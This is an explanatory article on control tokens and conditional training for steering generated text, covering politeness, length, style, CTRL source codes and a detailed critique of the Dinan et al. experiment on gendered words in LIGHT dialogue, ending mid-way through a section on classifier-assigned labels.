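# Control tokens for steering the attributes of generated text

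## How a control token works, from politeness tags to CTRL

A control token is a marker added to a text to state one of its attributes, such as its politeness, length or source website. The marker can be a new symbol, a number or ordinary words. Once a language model has trained on many texts marked this way, a user can steer it by choosing the marker. If the user chooses "polite", for example, the model mostly writes politely. To tag a text is to add a control token to it, and the labeller is whatever assigns the token, such as a word list, a classifier or a person.

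The technique took shape in machine translation around 2016. Researchers soon used it to control the length of news summaries, the style of film reviews and the politeness of chatbots. In 2019, a team at Salesforce trained a large general-purpose model with a control token at the start of every training sequence. Much of the technique's appeal is its simplicity. In the plainest version, only the data change, while the model's architecture and training objective stay the same. This simplicity also limits the technique, because the model learns what a token means only from the labelled data.

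### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this one comes next. The probability of a whole text x, made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". To generate text, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far and runs the model again.

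At each position in a training text, the training program calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. A model with a low loss reproduces the patterns in its data, good and bad, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. At a perplexity of 24, the model's uncertainty at each step is about the same as in a choice among 24 equally likely tokens.

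### Conditional training

Conditional training is ordinary next-token training on tagged text. It goes like this:

1. A labeller gives each training text a value of the attribute, say "polite" or "other".
2. A script adds the matching control token, c, where the model will see it, often at the start of the text.
3. The model trains as before, except that c is now among the things it predicts from.
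4. When the time comes to generate, the user picks c and the model continues from there.

Each factor in the product gains one more condition:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

That is the whole method. What it does to the model's output is easier to see in another form, which follows from Bayes' rule, the identity that turns a conditional probability around:

p(x | c) = p(x) × p(c | x) / p(c)

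Here p(x) is how often the text appears in the whole training data, p(c) is the share of the data that carries the token, and p(c | x) is the chance that a text like x carries it. The token reweights the training data by multiplying each text's probability by p(c | x) / p(c), so a text becomes more or less likely depending on whether texts like it carried the token more or less often than average.

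Suppose the training data are 100 help desk replies, 30 of them polite. The word "please" occurs in 24 of the polite replies and in 7 of the other 70.

| | With "please" | Without "please" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite replies | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Other replies | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| All replies | 31 | 69 | 100 |

An untagged model that has learned these data exactly uses "please" in 31% of its replies. A tagged model uses it in 80% of replies under the "polite" token (24 in 30) and 10% under the other token (7 in 70). Bayes' rule gives the same 80%. Of the 31 replies with "please", 24 are polite, so p(c | x) is about 0.774. Dividing this by 0.3, the share of all replies that are polite, gives 2.58, and 2.58 times 31% is 80%.

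A reply that never occurred in the data has probability zero, which no factor can raise. Because p(c | x) cannot exceed 1, the token in this example can multiply the frequency of a phrase by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so a phrase found in one reply in a hundred will appear in at most 3.3% of replies. A fifth of the polite replies in the data had no "please", and the same share of replies generated with the token will lack it. The reweighting applies to whole texts, so if the polite replies were longer than the rest, the token will also produce longer replies.

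This describes a model that has learned its data perfectly. A real network only approximates the conditional distribution, which is sometimes useful because it can then produce sensible text for combinations that never appeared in the data. The arithmetic is still the right first guess about what a token will do.

### Why the model comes to depend on the token

No line in the training program tells the network to use the control token. Its predictions come to depend on the token only where that lowers the loss, and it lowers the loss only where the token carries information that the preceding text does not. Applying Bayes' rule to a single step makes this exact:

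p(next token | text so far, c) = p(next token | text so far) × p(c | text so far and next token) / p(c | text so far)

If the text so far makes it certain that the reply is polite, both terms in the fraction equal 1 and the control token has no effect.

In the help-desk data, the token makes it easier to predict whether a reply contains "please". Without the token, the uncertainty is 0.89 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With it, the average uncertainty drops to 0.54 bits, so the model learns to use the token during training. Now suppose that every polite reply answers a courteous customer and every other reply answers a curt one. A model that has seen the customer's message already predicts "please" at 80% after courteous messages and at 10% after curt ones. The token adds no information, so the loss is the same with or without it. The model may therefore never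 learn to connect the token with polite wording, and setting "polite" after a curt message could fail to produce a polite reply.

### Attributes that the source text leaves open

English has one "you" where German has the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie*, and an English sentence often doesn't show which of them to use in translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, trained a translation model on 5.58 million pairs of English and German film subtitles. They labelled the pairs by applying grammar rules to the German side, using the English only to resolve an ambiguous pronoun at the start of a German sentence. This marked 0.48 million pairs as polite and 1.09 million as informal, and left the rest as neutral. They then added a token for the polite or familiar form to the end of the English sentence.

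Only a random half of the labelled pairs got their token, so that the model would still translate well when a user set none. Neutral sentences got a random token half the time, so that the model would learn to ignore the token when a sentence addresses nobody, instead of adding pronouns to match it.

On 2,000 test sentences containing "you", the model without a token produced 351 polite translations and 1,471 informal ones. With the polite token it produced 1,728 polite and 64 informal, and with the informal token 28 polite and 1,831 informal; the remainder were neutral. For example, "Give me the telephone!" became *Gib mir das Telefon!* with the informal token and *Geben Sie mir das Telefon!* with the polite one. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 20.7 to 23.9 when the token matched the form in the human version, and fell to 17.9 when every sentence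 got the polite token. The gain depends on the user knowing the right form, since the model did not determine it.

The model translated one sentence, "You foolish boy", with *du* under either token. Sennrich and colleagues attribute this to the words, since neither "foolish" nor "boy" is likely in polite speech. In the formula, p(c | text so far) was close to zero for the polite token even before the model produced the German pronoun, and the model had seen almost nothing to reweight.

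The token's effect is even clearer when it sets the output language. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a single model for many language pairs, in which an artificial token at the start of the source sentence specifies the language of the translation. The architecture was otherwise unchanged. An English sentence doesn't indicate that its reader wants Spanish, so the token alone determines the output language.

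### Length, and how much a token is worth

Summaries raised the same issue with a graded attribute, length, because an article does not determine how long its summary should be. In *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016) trained on 3.6 million pairs of a news story's first sentence and its headline. They controlled length through the decoder, the half of the network that writes the output, and did not yet use a token in the text. In one design, the decoder received a learned vector at every step representing the number of bytes left, which fell as it produced words. In another, the desired length was used only to set the decoder's initial memory.

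They compared these designs with two cruder methods that intervened only during generation, one by forbidding the model to stop early and the other by discarding candidates of the wrong length. At targets of 50 and 75 bytes, the learned designs tended to give better headlines, but at 30 bytes there was no significant difference. They thought this was probably because the model had seen too few examples of such steep compression, since headlines in the training set averaged 30% of the length of the sentence and the 30-byte target required about 15%.

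In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017) used plain markers to control summaries. They sorted summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, about 287,000 in the training set, into ten length bins of roughly equal size and put each summary's bin marker in front of its article. Other markers named a person or place that the summary should mention, or the outlet whose style it should follow. For the person or place, they chose one that the human summary mentioned but their untagged model had left out, because a marker for something the model would have mentioned anyway would have taught it little.

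To measure how much each marker helped, they set it to the value that fitted the human summary and scored the output on ROUGE, another measure of word overlap. The model scored 37.73 without markers, 39.16 with the length marker and 38.17 with the marker for a person or place. The outlet marker gave no improvement, at 37.68. (The paper's text reports gains a quarter of a point larger because it measures them from an earlier baseline of 37.48.) This order is about what one would expect. The length of a summary is hard to guess from the article, even for people. The people and places that matter are easier to guess, and the summaries generated without markers already contained most of them. The outlet marker may not have helped because the two outlets in the data are too similar in style, or because the article already shows which outlet it came from.

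Fan and colleagues also thought their marker was more effective than the earlier length controls, but the evidence for this is weak. On a shared test at 75 bytes, their model scored 30.00, against 25.87 for one of the designs of Kikuchi and colleagues. The same model with no length marker had already scored 29.88, so nearly all of the difference came from a better summariser. The comparison does support the claim that the marker is simple and does not reduce quality.

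Markers worked less well when they requested something uncommon in the training data. When the marker named someone from the first three sentences of an article, the summary mentioned them 61% of the time, compared with 15% for the untagged model. For people and places drawn from anywhere in the article, the rates were 34% and 8%. That is still a fourfold increase, but from a lower baseline, because human summaries seldom mention minor figures from late in an article.

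More surprisingly, the markers helped even when nobody used them to steer. Fan and colleagues fixed the length and outlet markers at the values that had worked best on separate data, and picked a person or place at random from the opening sentences. Scores on the full-text version of the dataset still rose from 38.23 to 39.75. They suggest that a model can use more of its capacity for the content when it doesn't have to predict the length.

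### Several attributes at once

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, moved from one or two attributes to six. They split about a million Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into 2.77 million sentences and labelled each for length, theme, sentiment, professional or amateur author, personal voice and heavy use of adjectives. Some labels came from the site's records and others from rules of thumb. A sentence with "I" or "my" counted as personal, and one with at least 35% adjectives counted as descriptive. They joined the six labels into one vector and fed it to the network at every step, instead of adding tokens to the text, so the model keeps receiving the labels however long the sentence gets.

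They then tested whether the model used its labels. On test sentences, perplexity was 24.4 for a model without labels and 23.3 for the labelled model with correct ones. When they gave the labelled model the wrong value, perplexity rose to 27.5 for personal voice, 27.2 for descriptiveness, 25 for professional authorship and 24.3 for sentiment. If the model had ignored the labels, perplexity would have stayed at 23.3. The rise was larger for labels that depended more closely on the words in the sentence. The "personal" label depended only on whether the sentence contained "I" or "my", while the sentiment label came from the score of the whole review and could easily be wrong for any one sentence.

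The generated sentences follow the same pattern. All of those meant to be personal contained "I" or "my", and 85.7% of those meant to be descriptive passed the adjective rule. No rule could identify the professional style, so human judges looked at pairs of sentences and tried to pick the one in a critic's voice. Their majority vote was right 72.1% of the time. The near-perfect scores are for attributes where the same rule labelled the training text and checked the output, so they show that the model learned the rule, but not that it learned to write in a personal voice.

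Ficler and Goldberg also tried training a separate model on only the sentences that have the wanted properties. With one or two properties and plenty of data, this dedicated model could do better than the single model trained on all the sentences. But each added property shrank the dedicated model's training set, and it soon fell behind.

In their last experiment, they removed from the training data all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, then retrained the network. For a combination that never occurs, p(c) is zero and the Bayes form is undefined. The network still produced sentences for the missing pair. All of them were in the personal voice, and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on such sentences. So a network can combine attributes that never appeared together in its training data, though less reliably.

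### Polite and inquisitive chatbots

Politeness is harder to detect in a reply than the word "I". A list of courteous words is a poor way to label replies, because the effect of "please" depends on its position in the sentence and the words around it ("could you" is softer than "can you"). Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, therefore trained a classifier on requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange that people had rated for politeness, then used it to score the replies in 245,000 excerpts of film dialogue.

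They also made the token continuous. They put a single politeness label at the start of the input and multiplied its embedding, the learned vector that represents the token in the network, by the classifier's score for the reply, between 0 and 1. At generation, the user chose the multiplier. On a scale of 1 to 5, human judges rated the resulting polite replies 3.63 for politeness, against 3.11 for the same system without the label. Quality was almost unchanged, at 3.39 with the label and 3.42 without. In a separate comparison, replies generated with multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 0 scored 3.70, 3.15 and 1.19 for politeness. An earlier version with separate tokens for polite, neutral and rude scored 3.52, 3.09 and 2.93, so the continuous label made the most difference for rude replies.

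Reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as a reward for polite replies, did about as well, scoring 3.50 for politeness and 3.54 for quality, but Niu and Bansal point out that it is less flexible. Training on the reward pushes a model either towards politeness or towards rudeness, whereas users of the labelled model can choose any level from rude to polite.

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues called the method conditional training and tested it in a large trial with human partners. Among other attributes, they controlled how often a chatbot asks questions. They wanted to set a rate rather than a yes or no for each reply, so they made eleven settings, from 0 to 10, and gave each one training replies in the matching proportion. Under setting 3, for example, three in ten replies contained a question mark. A model that learns this conditional distribution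 must ask a question about 30% of the time at that setting, but can do so where questions suit the conversation. The results closely matched the targets, with the share of replies containing a question ranging from 1.40% to 97.72% across the settings.

For specificity, the use of rarer words in place of stock phrases, they divided the replies into ten buckets. They compared the control setting with weighted decoding, which leaves training unchanged and adds a bonus for rare words while the model writes. When someone mentioned studying law, the control settings gave replies ranging from "Sounds like you are a great person!" to "That sounds like a rewarding career!" The bonus raised the rarity score to as much as 72%, compared with at most 24% for the control settings shown, but at that extreme the reply was a jumble of foreign words. Reweighting would predict this difference, because a conditionally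 trained model mostly stays among the kinds of replies that people wrote, which makes its own replies sensible but tame.

The method failed for two of their attributes, repetition and relatedness. It could not control repetition because the human conversations contained too few repetitive replies to learn from. Relatedness, meaning how closely a reply takes up what the partner has just said, had enough examples, and its label carried information that the partner's message lacked, but the model learned only a very weak link between the label and the reply. See and colleagues conclude that the model could learn simple properties of its output but not a relation between output and input. The token must therefore carry new information, but the network must also be able to learn what the token refers to, and theirs was a two-layer recurrent network, small even for its time.

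The human trial covered 28 versions of the chatbot, each with more than 100 partners. People found it most engaging when 65.7% of its replies contained a question, more than double the 28.8% in the human conversations it had learned from. They thought it the best listener when 48.9% did. The best value of an attribute evidently differs from its value in the training data and depends on the purpose, which is a good argument for letting users set it after training. Later in 2019, *Queens are Powerful too*, by Dinan, Fan and colleagues, applied the same kind of control to gendered words, citing the work on length, summaries and chat as forerunners.

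### CTRL: the source of a text as its label

Each of these systems did one narrow job, and most needed a labeller built for the purpose. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a general language model with 1.63 billion parameters on about 140 gigabytes of text. Building classifiers for all of that text was impractical, so they used the source of each text as its label.

CTRL calls a control token a control code. Each training sequence was 256 or 512 tokens long and began with the code for its source. "Wikipedia" and "Books" mark text from those sources, "Reviews" marks Amazon reviews, and dozens of other codes mark Reddit forums, such as "Horror" for one that collects scary stories and "Legal" for one that gives legal advice. Some sources allowed a second code. A review could carry its star rating, from 1 to 5, and a web page carried its full address.

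The same opening words continue differently under different codes. "My neighbor is" becomes a complaint about a jerk under "Relationships" and a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under "Legal". Web addresses were the most flexible codes, because the model had learned what text tends to go with their parts. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, it wrote about George W. Bush when the address contained the year 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018, although nobody had designed a code for dates. The date only made names associated with similar dates more likely, so the text could still be wrong. The address for September 2007 produced a meeting with Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

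Keskar and colleagues illustrated this control with samples but gave no success rates, as the translation and film-review experiments had, so it is hard to say how often the codes worked. The samples include combinations absent from the training data. For example, when a code for a dieting forum was joined to a prompt in the English–German translation format, the model wrote alternating English and German lines about losing ten kilos.

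They also used Bayes' rule to estimate which source a text most likely came from. The model supplies p(x | c), the probability of text x given source c, and p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) × p(c). They gave every source the same p(c), because using the sources' true shares of the training data favoured the biggest ones too heavily. For "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean", the top-ranked sources are forums on fitness, weight loss and the ketogenic diet, in that order. The ranking is sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie", the top source is a forum for unpopular opinions if the sentence ends in a full stop, and one for simple explanations if it does not.

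CTRL was briefly the largest publicly released language model. Labels taken from a text's source suited training on this scale because they take almost no effort to collect and are available for any amount of text. But they are imprecise. A forum's code stands for its topics, tone, layout and regulars' opinions all at once, so a user who wants only the tone has no code for it. The set of codes is also fixed once training ends. Zandie and Mahoor's main complaint about conditional training, in *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021), is that it requires assembling a dataset with the wanted features and training a large model on it, and the resulting model is restricted to the codes in that dataset.

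## The Dinan experiment on gendered words in dialogue

In 2019 Dinan and colleagues used control tokens to counter a social bias, which they said nobody had done before. They wanted a chatbot that talks about women as readily as about men, so they controlled whether a reply contains any male words and whether it contains any female words. This attribute is simple enough that a reader can check most of the labels by eye, but it doesn't capture all sexism, because a reply can be sexist without containing any gendered words.

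### Counting gendered words

Dinan and colleagues began with the training text of six dialogue datasets. Using a published list of male and female words, they counted how many words were gendered and how many of those were male.

| Dataset | Male words, % of gendered words | Gendered words, % of all words |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 73.4 | 0.94 |
| Reddit | 69.8 | 1.32 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 65.9 | 0.08 |
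| Daily Dialog | 59.0 | 1.02 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 53.5 | 2.07 |
| ConvAI2 | 50.1 | 1.28 |

LIGHT had the largest skew and became the test case. It is a text adventure game set in a medieval fantasy world. Crowdworkers wrote almost all of it for *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019). Some workers described 663 locations, such as graveyards and castles. Others wrote 1,755 characters, from trolls to village clerks, each with a persona of three to five sentences. Pairs of workers then played characters meeting in one of the locations, producing 10,777 dialogues.

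Bias could enter at each of these stages and carry over to the next. Dinan and colleagues asked annotators to label each character's gender, and the annotators labeled 258 characters male, 159 female, and 1,460 neutral. The personas contained 1,238 references to men and 439 to women, often because they defined a woman by her husband or father. In one dialogue, a worker played a wife who spends her days cooking and cleaning, and talked to a merchant almost entirely about the dust in the room.

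Dinan and colleagues were concerned about sexism, but they counted gendered words because people disagree about what is sexist. Three annotators checked every persona for offensive content, and the researchers removed the just over 2% that at least one annotator flagged. None of the annotators objected to the farmer's wife whose husband "only seems to stay with me out of duty". The researchers also point out that crowdworkers had written the personas, so other crowdworkers were unlikely to be good at spotting their problems.

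### Three remedies

The first remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, uses a script to copy every dialogue and replace each gendered word in the copy with its counterpart from a list of pairs, so "grandmother" becomes "grandfather" and "he" becomes "she". The model then trains on both the originals and the copies. The method changes only words on the list, and it can produce ungrammatical sentences. For instance, "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", and a simple substitution will sometimes pick the wrong one.

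The second remedy was to have people write new material. Workers swapped the gender of existing personas by hand, then invented new characters after seeing examples such as a woman who loves exploring unknown places. Although they were told to avoid stereotypes, they created three times as many men as women, and the researchers say they excluded those male characters. Other workers used the balanced set of personas to write 507 new dialogues, and were told to assume that men and women are equals in the characters' world. These dialogues contain 6,658 utterances, about 6% of the size of the original dataset.

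The third remedy was the control token. Dinan and colleagues trained five models: one with each remedy, a baseline with none, and one called ALL with all three. All five started from the same network, which had already been trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments to continue conversations. Its encoder processes the conversation so far, and its decoder generates the reply.

### Four bins and a token

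A script checks each reply in the training data against a list of gendered nouns and adjectives, combined from several published lists. It sorts the replies into four bins, based on whether a reply has at least one female word and whether it has at least one male word. Each bin has its own token.

| Bin | Notation in the paper | Share of test replies |
|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | F⁰M⁰ | 60.65% |
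| Male words only | F⁰M⁺ | 27.21% |
| Female words only | F⁺M⁰ | 7.61% |
| Both | F⁺M⁺ | 4.63% |

The labels in the 2019 experiment came from word lists, not a classifier, and the token went at the end of the input, after the last thing anyone had said. Descriptions of the experiment often get these two details wrong, probably because *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020), a later paper by most of the same researchers, uses a classifier for labelling and puts its tokens first. The 2019 experiment did use a classifier to check the finished models' replies for offensive language.

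In one example from the test data, a character accuses another of killing their mother and of planning to marry a different woman. The other answers, "This is your new mother and you must respect her!" The crowdworker playing the first character then wrote, "Hey lady, how are you doing." The researchers used this human response as the reference reply and compared the models' replies with it.

1. **Labelling.** The script finds "lady" among the female words and finds no male word, so the reply goes into the bin for female words only.
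2. **Training.** For a training dialogue, the script appends that bin's token to the conversation so far and gives the result to the encoder. The decoder learns to predict the human reply, and the token helps it with words like "lady". (This particular dialogue was in the test set, so no model trained on it.)
3. **Generation.** The researchers give the model the conversation followed by a token, and the decoder writes a reply of its own. With the token for female words only, ALL wrote "i am sorry mother". The baseline, which takes no token, wrote "i am sorry father".

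The two replies contain the same apology and differ in one noun. The baseline's version is arguably better, since the previous speaker is about to marry the new mother and is presumably the father. A male word in a reply is not always a sign of bias, even when the human used a female one.

The bin shares also suggest that the rarer tokens could change the model's output much more. If the training replies fall into the bins in about the same proportions as the test replies, then under the reweighting formula the token for no gendered words can multiply a phrase's frequency by at most 1.6, and the token for female but no male words can multiply it by at most 13.

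### What the models wrote

For the main comparison, the researchers gave the two models that take tokens the bin of each reference reply. The table shows the percentage of gendered words in each model's output that were male. A perfect match with the human replies would be 100 in the second row, 0 in the third and 50.71 in the fourth.

| Gendered words in the reference reply | Baseline | Swapped words | New dialogues | Token only | ALL |
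|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.39 | 71.03 | 82.44 | 68.75 | 64.19 |
| Male only | 90.26 | 68.57 | 86.43 | 98.08 | 97.94 |
| Female only | 77.99 | 56.18 | 72.10 | 2.69 | 7.13 |
| Both | 80.05 | 58.01 | 86.50 | 45.86 | 50.94 |

The best-known result is in the third row. Where the human had used only female words, nearly 78% of the baseline's gendered words were male. This figure is a share of gendered words, not of replies. In one conversation, after a character introduced herself as Abigail, the baseline continued with "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom," while ALL wrote "i am the queen's daughter!"

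In every row, the baseline's male share is higher than the 73.4% in LIGHT, and Dinan and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the bias in its data. A model that has learned its data perfectly will reproduce the proportions in them, as in the previous section's arithmetic, only if the program draws words at random from the model's probabilities. Here the program used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step and outputs the best complete one. If the model gives "king" a probability of 60% at some point and "queen" 40%, random drawing would produce "queen" four times in ten, while a search for the most probable reply will produce "king" almost every time. Dinan and colleagues also suspect the search, because it tends to favour generic text.

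The skew seems to have come largely from LIGHT, judging by two other models in the paper. One was trained only on Reddit, and the other was trained on Reddit and then on ConvAI2, the dataset with equal numbers of male and female words. When the reference reply had only female words, 52.99% and 51.6% of the gendered words in these models' replies were male, about 25 points below the baseline.

Swapping words brought the male share closer to even in every row. It also made gendered words rarer, from 2.37% of the generated words to 0.88% where the reference reply had none, and from 3.66% to 1.38% where it had only male ones. Beam search may also have caused this drop. If "king" and "queen" become equally likely, each is less likely than "king" was before, and some neutral wording can be more likely than either. The new dialogues had the smallest effect, and where the reference reply had both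 kinds of word, they moved the male share further from even.

Only the models with a token could move in either direction on request. When the token specified no gendered words, such words fell from 2.37% of the output to 0.14%. On this measure, the token worked without the other two remedies. When female words were requested, the token-only model did better than ALL, producing 2.69% male words compared with 7.13%.

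To check the quality of the replies, the researchers measured their word overlap with the reference replies. This score, F1, combines the share of the generated words that occur in the reference reply with the share of the reference reply's words that occur in the generated one. The baseline scored 11.42 out of 100, the model with swapped words 11.62, the one with new dialogues 10.44, the one with only the token 11.38, and ALL 11.99. All the scores are low because a remark in a conversation has many possible answers. The researchers write that each remedy improved F1, but in their figures the new dialogues lowered it by 0.98 points and the token alone lowered it by 0.04.

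The existing classifier for offensive language flagged 13.0% of the human replies, 14.25% of the baseline's and 10.37% of ALL's. So the baseline was slightly more offensive than the people it learned from, and ALL was less offensive than both. Dinan and colleagues caution in the first version of the paper that the classifier was trained on text written by people, and that its results on text written by models need further study.

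Finally, crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each of two models, the baseline and ALL, with ALL's control token set to the value for no gendered words. Evaluators then read one conversation from each model and chose which was more engaging and in which the model's gender was harder to guess. They found ALL's gender significantly harder to guess and saw no difference in engagingness. Asking directly which model was more sexist had worked less well.

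### How much of this is due to the token

The main table favors the two models with tokens, because the researchers gave them information about the human reference reply that the other models lacked. When the reference reply had only female words, the token-only model received an instruction to use only female words. Its result of 2.69% shows that it follows the instruction, but not what it would do in a real conversation, where there is no reference reply and somebody has to choose the setting.

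Dinan and colleagues ran a second test that avoids this problem. They gave the ALL model the same token for every test reply, whatever the human had written. The ranges below cover the four groups of reference replies.

| Token for every reply | Gendered words, % of generated words | Male words, % of gendered words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | 0.14 to 0.24 | 25 to 82 | 11.61 |
| Male words only | 6.27 to 7.22 | 96 to 98 | 10.60 |
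| Female words only | 4.77 to 5.84 | 7 to 16 | 10.57 |
| Both | 8.81 to 9.60 | 49 to 55 | 9.79 |

This is much better evidence that the token works, because changing it in the same conversations lowers the male share from about 97% to about 12%. The wide range in the first row means little, because it describes only a handful of words. The surrounding conversation still has a small effect. Under the female token, the male share was 7% when the human had used only female words and 16% when the human had used only male ones.

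The paper describes the differences in F1 as small, but the drop from the baseline's 11.42 to 9.79, about a seventh, seems larger than that. Part of the drop was unavoidable because only one reference reply in twenty contains both kinds of gendered word, so a model that always writes both will match the other replies less well.

The token probably doesn't explain ALL's higher F1 in the main comparison. Without the other remedies, it left the score unchanged, even though the model was given the right bin. The bin of a reply carries only about 1.4 bits of information, and LIGHT's utterances average about 18 words, so it can't help much in predicting the rest of the reply. Swapping words raised the score to 11.62 without a token, and ALL scored 11.61 when its token was fixed at no gendered words. Most of the improvement over the baseline therefore looks like an effect of the extra data.

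ALL was trained on much more data, since the swapped copies alone doubled the dataset. Dinan and colleagues argue that the extra data cannot by itself explain ALL's results, because the model trained with the new dialogues also had more data and did worse. But those dialogues added only about 6%. A fairer check would have compared ALL with a model trained on an equal amount of other text without a token.

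The cause of the drop in offensive replies is even less clear. The paper reports a figure for ALL but not for the token-only model. The drop could come from the token, the swapped words, or the new dialogues, whose writers were told to treat men and women as equals, and the published results don't separate these causes. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), who include Dinan, cite the experiment as showing that models with this kind of control are less offensive and just as engaging. This simplifies the result, because both findings are for ALL.

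The human comparison needs a similar reservation, and it has another weakness as a test of balance. With the token set to no gendered words, the model hardly mentions men or women, so its gender is hard to guess. The original complaint was that LIGHT has too few women, and this setting cuts mentions of men without adding mentions of women. The token for both kinds of word gives a nearly even split, but it makes almost one word in ten gendered, a higher rate than in the human-written LIGHT dialogue in any of the four bins. Someone running the game could choose the token at random for each reply, with "male only" and "female only" equally likely and "no gendered words" more common than either. This would be closer to parity, but it would ignore whether the speaker is a king or a queen, and the published tests don't include it.

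Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists omit "hag" and "wench", although both are common in LIGHT. A reply that contains "wench" but no listed word goes into the bin for no gendered words, so the model learns to associate "wench" with that bin's control token. If the model later writes "wench" under that token, the scoring misses it too, because it uses the same lists. The rules for personal film reviews have the same problem.

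The lists also contain some unexpected words. The paper gives "You are sweet!" as an example of a reply with only female words, and "You too violent. Lets call a truce" as one with only male words. Neither reply mentions a man or a woman, so the adjectives must have determined the bins. The female token therefore stands for being sweet as well as for words like "queen" and "she". This is awkward for an experiment meant to reduce stereotypes, because the training data link sweetness with women and violence with men.

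The method does not address stereotypes expressed without gendered words. When the wife in LIGHT says that the room will take a while to clean, she uses no words that would be on an ordinary list of male and female words. The model can produce the same line for the same character under the token for no gendered words, and the line will score as a success.

### A replication with a different baseline

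Dinan and colleagues released their data with a separate switch for each remedy, which makes the experiment fairly easy to repeat. Eaton and Naghavi (2022) repeated it in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*. They used the same pretrained network, which has about 87.5 million parameters, and trained the token-only model in under an hour and a half on a single graphics processor. Each of their tokens was a short label of ordinary letters and digits, with one 1 or 0 for female words and another for male words.

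The token again steered the model's use of gendered words. When the reference reply had only female words, 4.70% of the token-only model's gendered words were male, and when it had only male words, 94.37% were. When the token specified no gendered words, they made up 0.69% of the output, compared with 5.48% for the baseline. The token worked least well in the rarest bin, where it requested both kinds of word. The male share there was 36.41%, further from an even split than the baseline's 46.28%.

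By their own count, Eaton and Naghavi's baseline showed little of the male bias that the token was supposed to correct. Male words made up 42% to 52% of its gendered words in all four groups, compared with 78% to 90% in the original baseline. Eaton and Naghavi suggest two explanations for the difference. They may have stopped training at a different point, since their models had higher F1 scores throughout, or the original researchers may have counted with a different word list. The lists do seem to have differed, as Eaton and Naghavi sorted replies with a single list of 1,049 words, while the original paper describes a combination of several. Their baseline also used gendered words about twice as often as the original one, which suggests that the two studies counted different words.

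The claim that the model amplifies the bias in LIGHT is therefore much less secure than the claim that a token can control the model's use of gendered words. The amplification claim depends on an absolute level, which can change with the word list and the training. Both studies found large differences between tokens, which is the evidence that tokens give control.

Eaton and Naghavi also trained a model with the swapped words and the token but without the 507 new dialogues. Its overall F1 was 15.31, compared with 15.56 when the dialogues were included, and the shares of gendered and male words changed by no more than about two percentage points. They doubt that the new dialogues were worth the expense. These results give some support to that view, but counts of gendered words would not show whether the dialogues achieved their main purpose of giving the women in the game activities other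 than housework.

Xu and colleagues at Facebook soon applied the token, with the same four bins, to a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, about thirty times the size of the original. They did not use the swapped copies or the new dialogues. For every reply, they set the token to the bin for no gendered words. They say the approach has "many limitations", since it recognises only two genders and only the words on a fixed list.

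## Labels assigned by classifiers, and what their errors do

A word list applies the same rule every time, but it only detects words, so it can't identify sarcasm or whether a reply sounds as if a woman wrote it. Researchers use classifiers for attributes like these, as Niu and Bansal did for politeness. *FAST* (2022), a paper on controllable text generation, describes labels inferred from the text by a rule or a classifier as common in practice. Classifiers make mistakes, and conditional training treats wrong labels the same as right ones, so the mistakes become part of what the token means.

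### Speaking about, to and as a woman

*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* replaces the word lists of the 2019 experiment with a classifier and splits gender into three attributes: the gender of the person a text is about (ABOUT), the person it addresses (TO) and the person speaking (AS). If a man talks to his brother about their mother, the text is about a woman, addressed to a man and spoken by a man, but a word list that finds "mother" captures only the first attribute. The researchers also point out that some words are gendered only in context, such as "bag", which is an insult to an elderly woman only when it follows "old".

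Many of the labels used to train the classifier were themselves guesses. The researchers inferred the gender of a biography's subject from the pronouns on the Wikipedia page, and a film character's gender from family words like "daughter" and statistics on American baby names. They assumed that each line in a film was addressed to whoever spoke next. For restaurant reviews, they relied on an earlier classifier's guess at the reviewer's gender. Where they didn't know the gender of a speaker or addressee, they assigned one at random and switched it between passes through the data, so that the classifier would learn to favour neither gender for such text.

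They then tested the classifier on lines of conversation that crowdworkers had rewritten so that most people would guess the intended gender, for instance by turning a chef into a "chef and nfl player". It was right 78% of the time about the addressee, 72% about the speaker and 63% about the person discussed. On ordinary conversations from ConvAI2, it was right only 53.6% of the time about the addressee and 54.8% about the speaker, where random guessing would score 50%. Its scores on film subtitles and LIGHT were between 57% and 60%.

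The researchers used this classifier to label 250,000 Reddit utterances. They put the matching token, such as "AS:feminine", in front of each one and trained a separate model for each of the three attributes. For comparison, they trained another model with tokens assigned using word lists, labelling an utterance feminine if it had more female words than male ones. They then had the models reply to 1,000 lines from ConvAI2 under each token and counted the gendered words in the replies.

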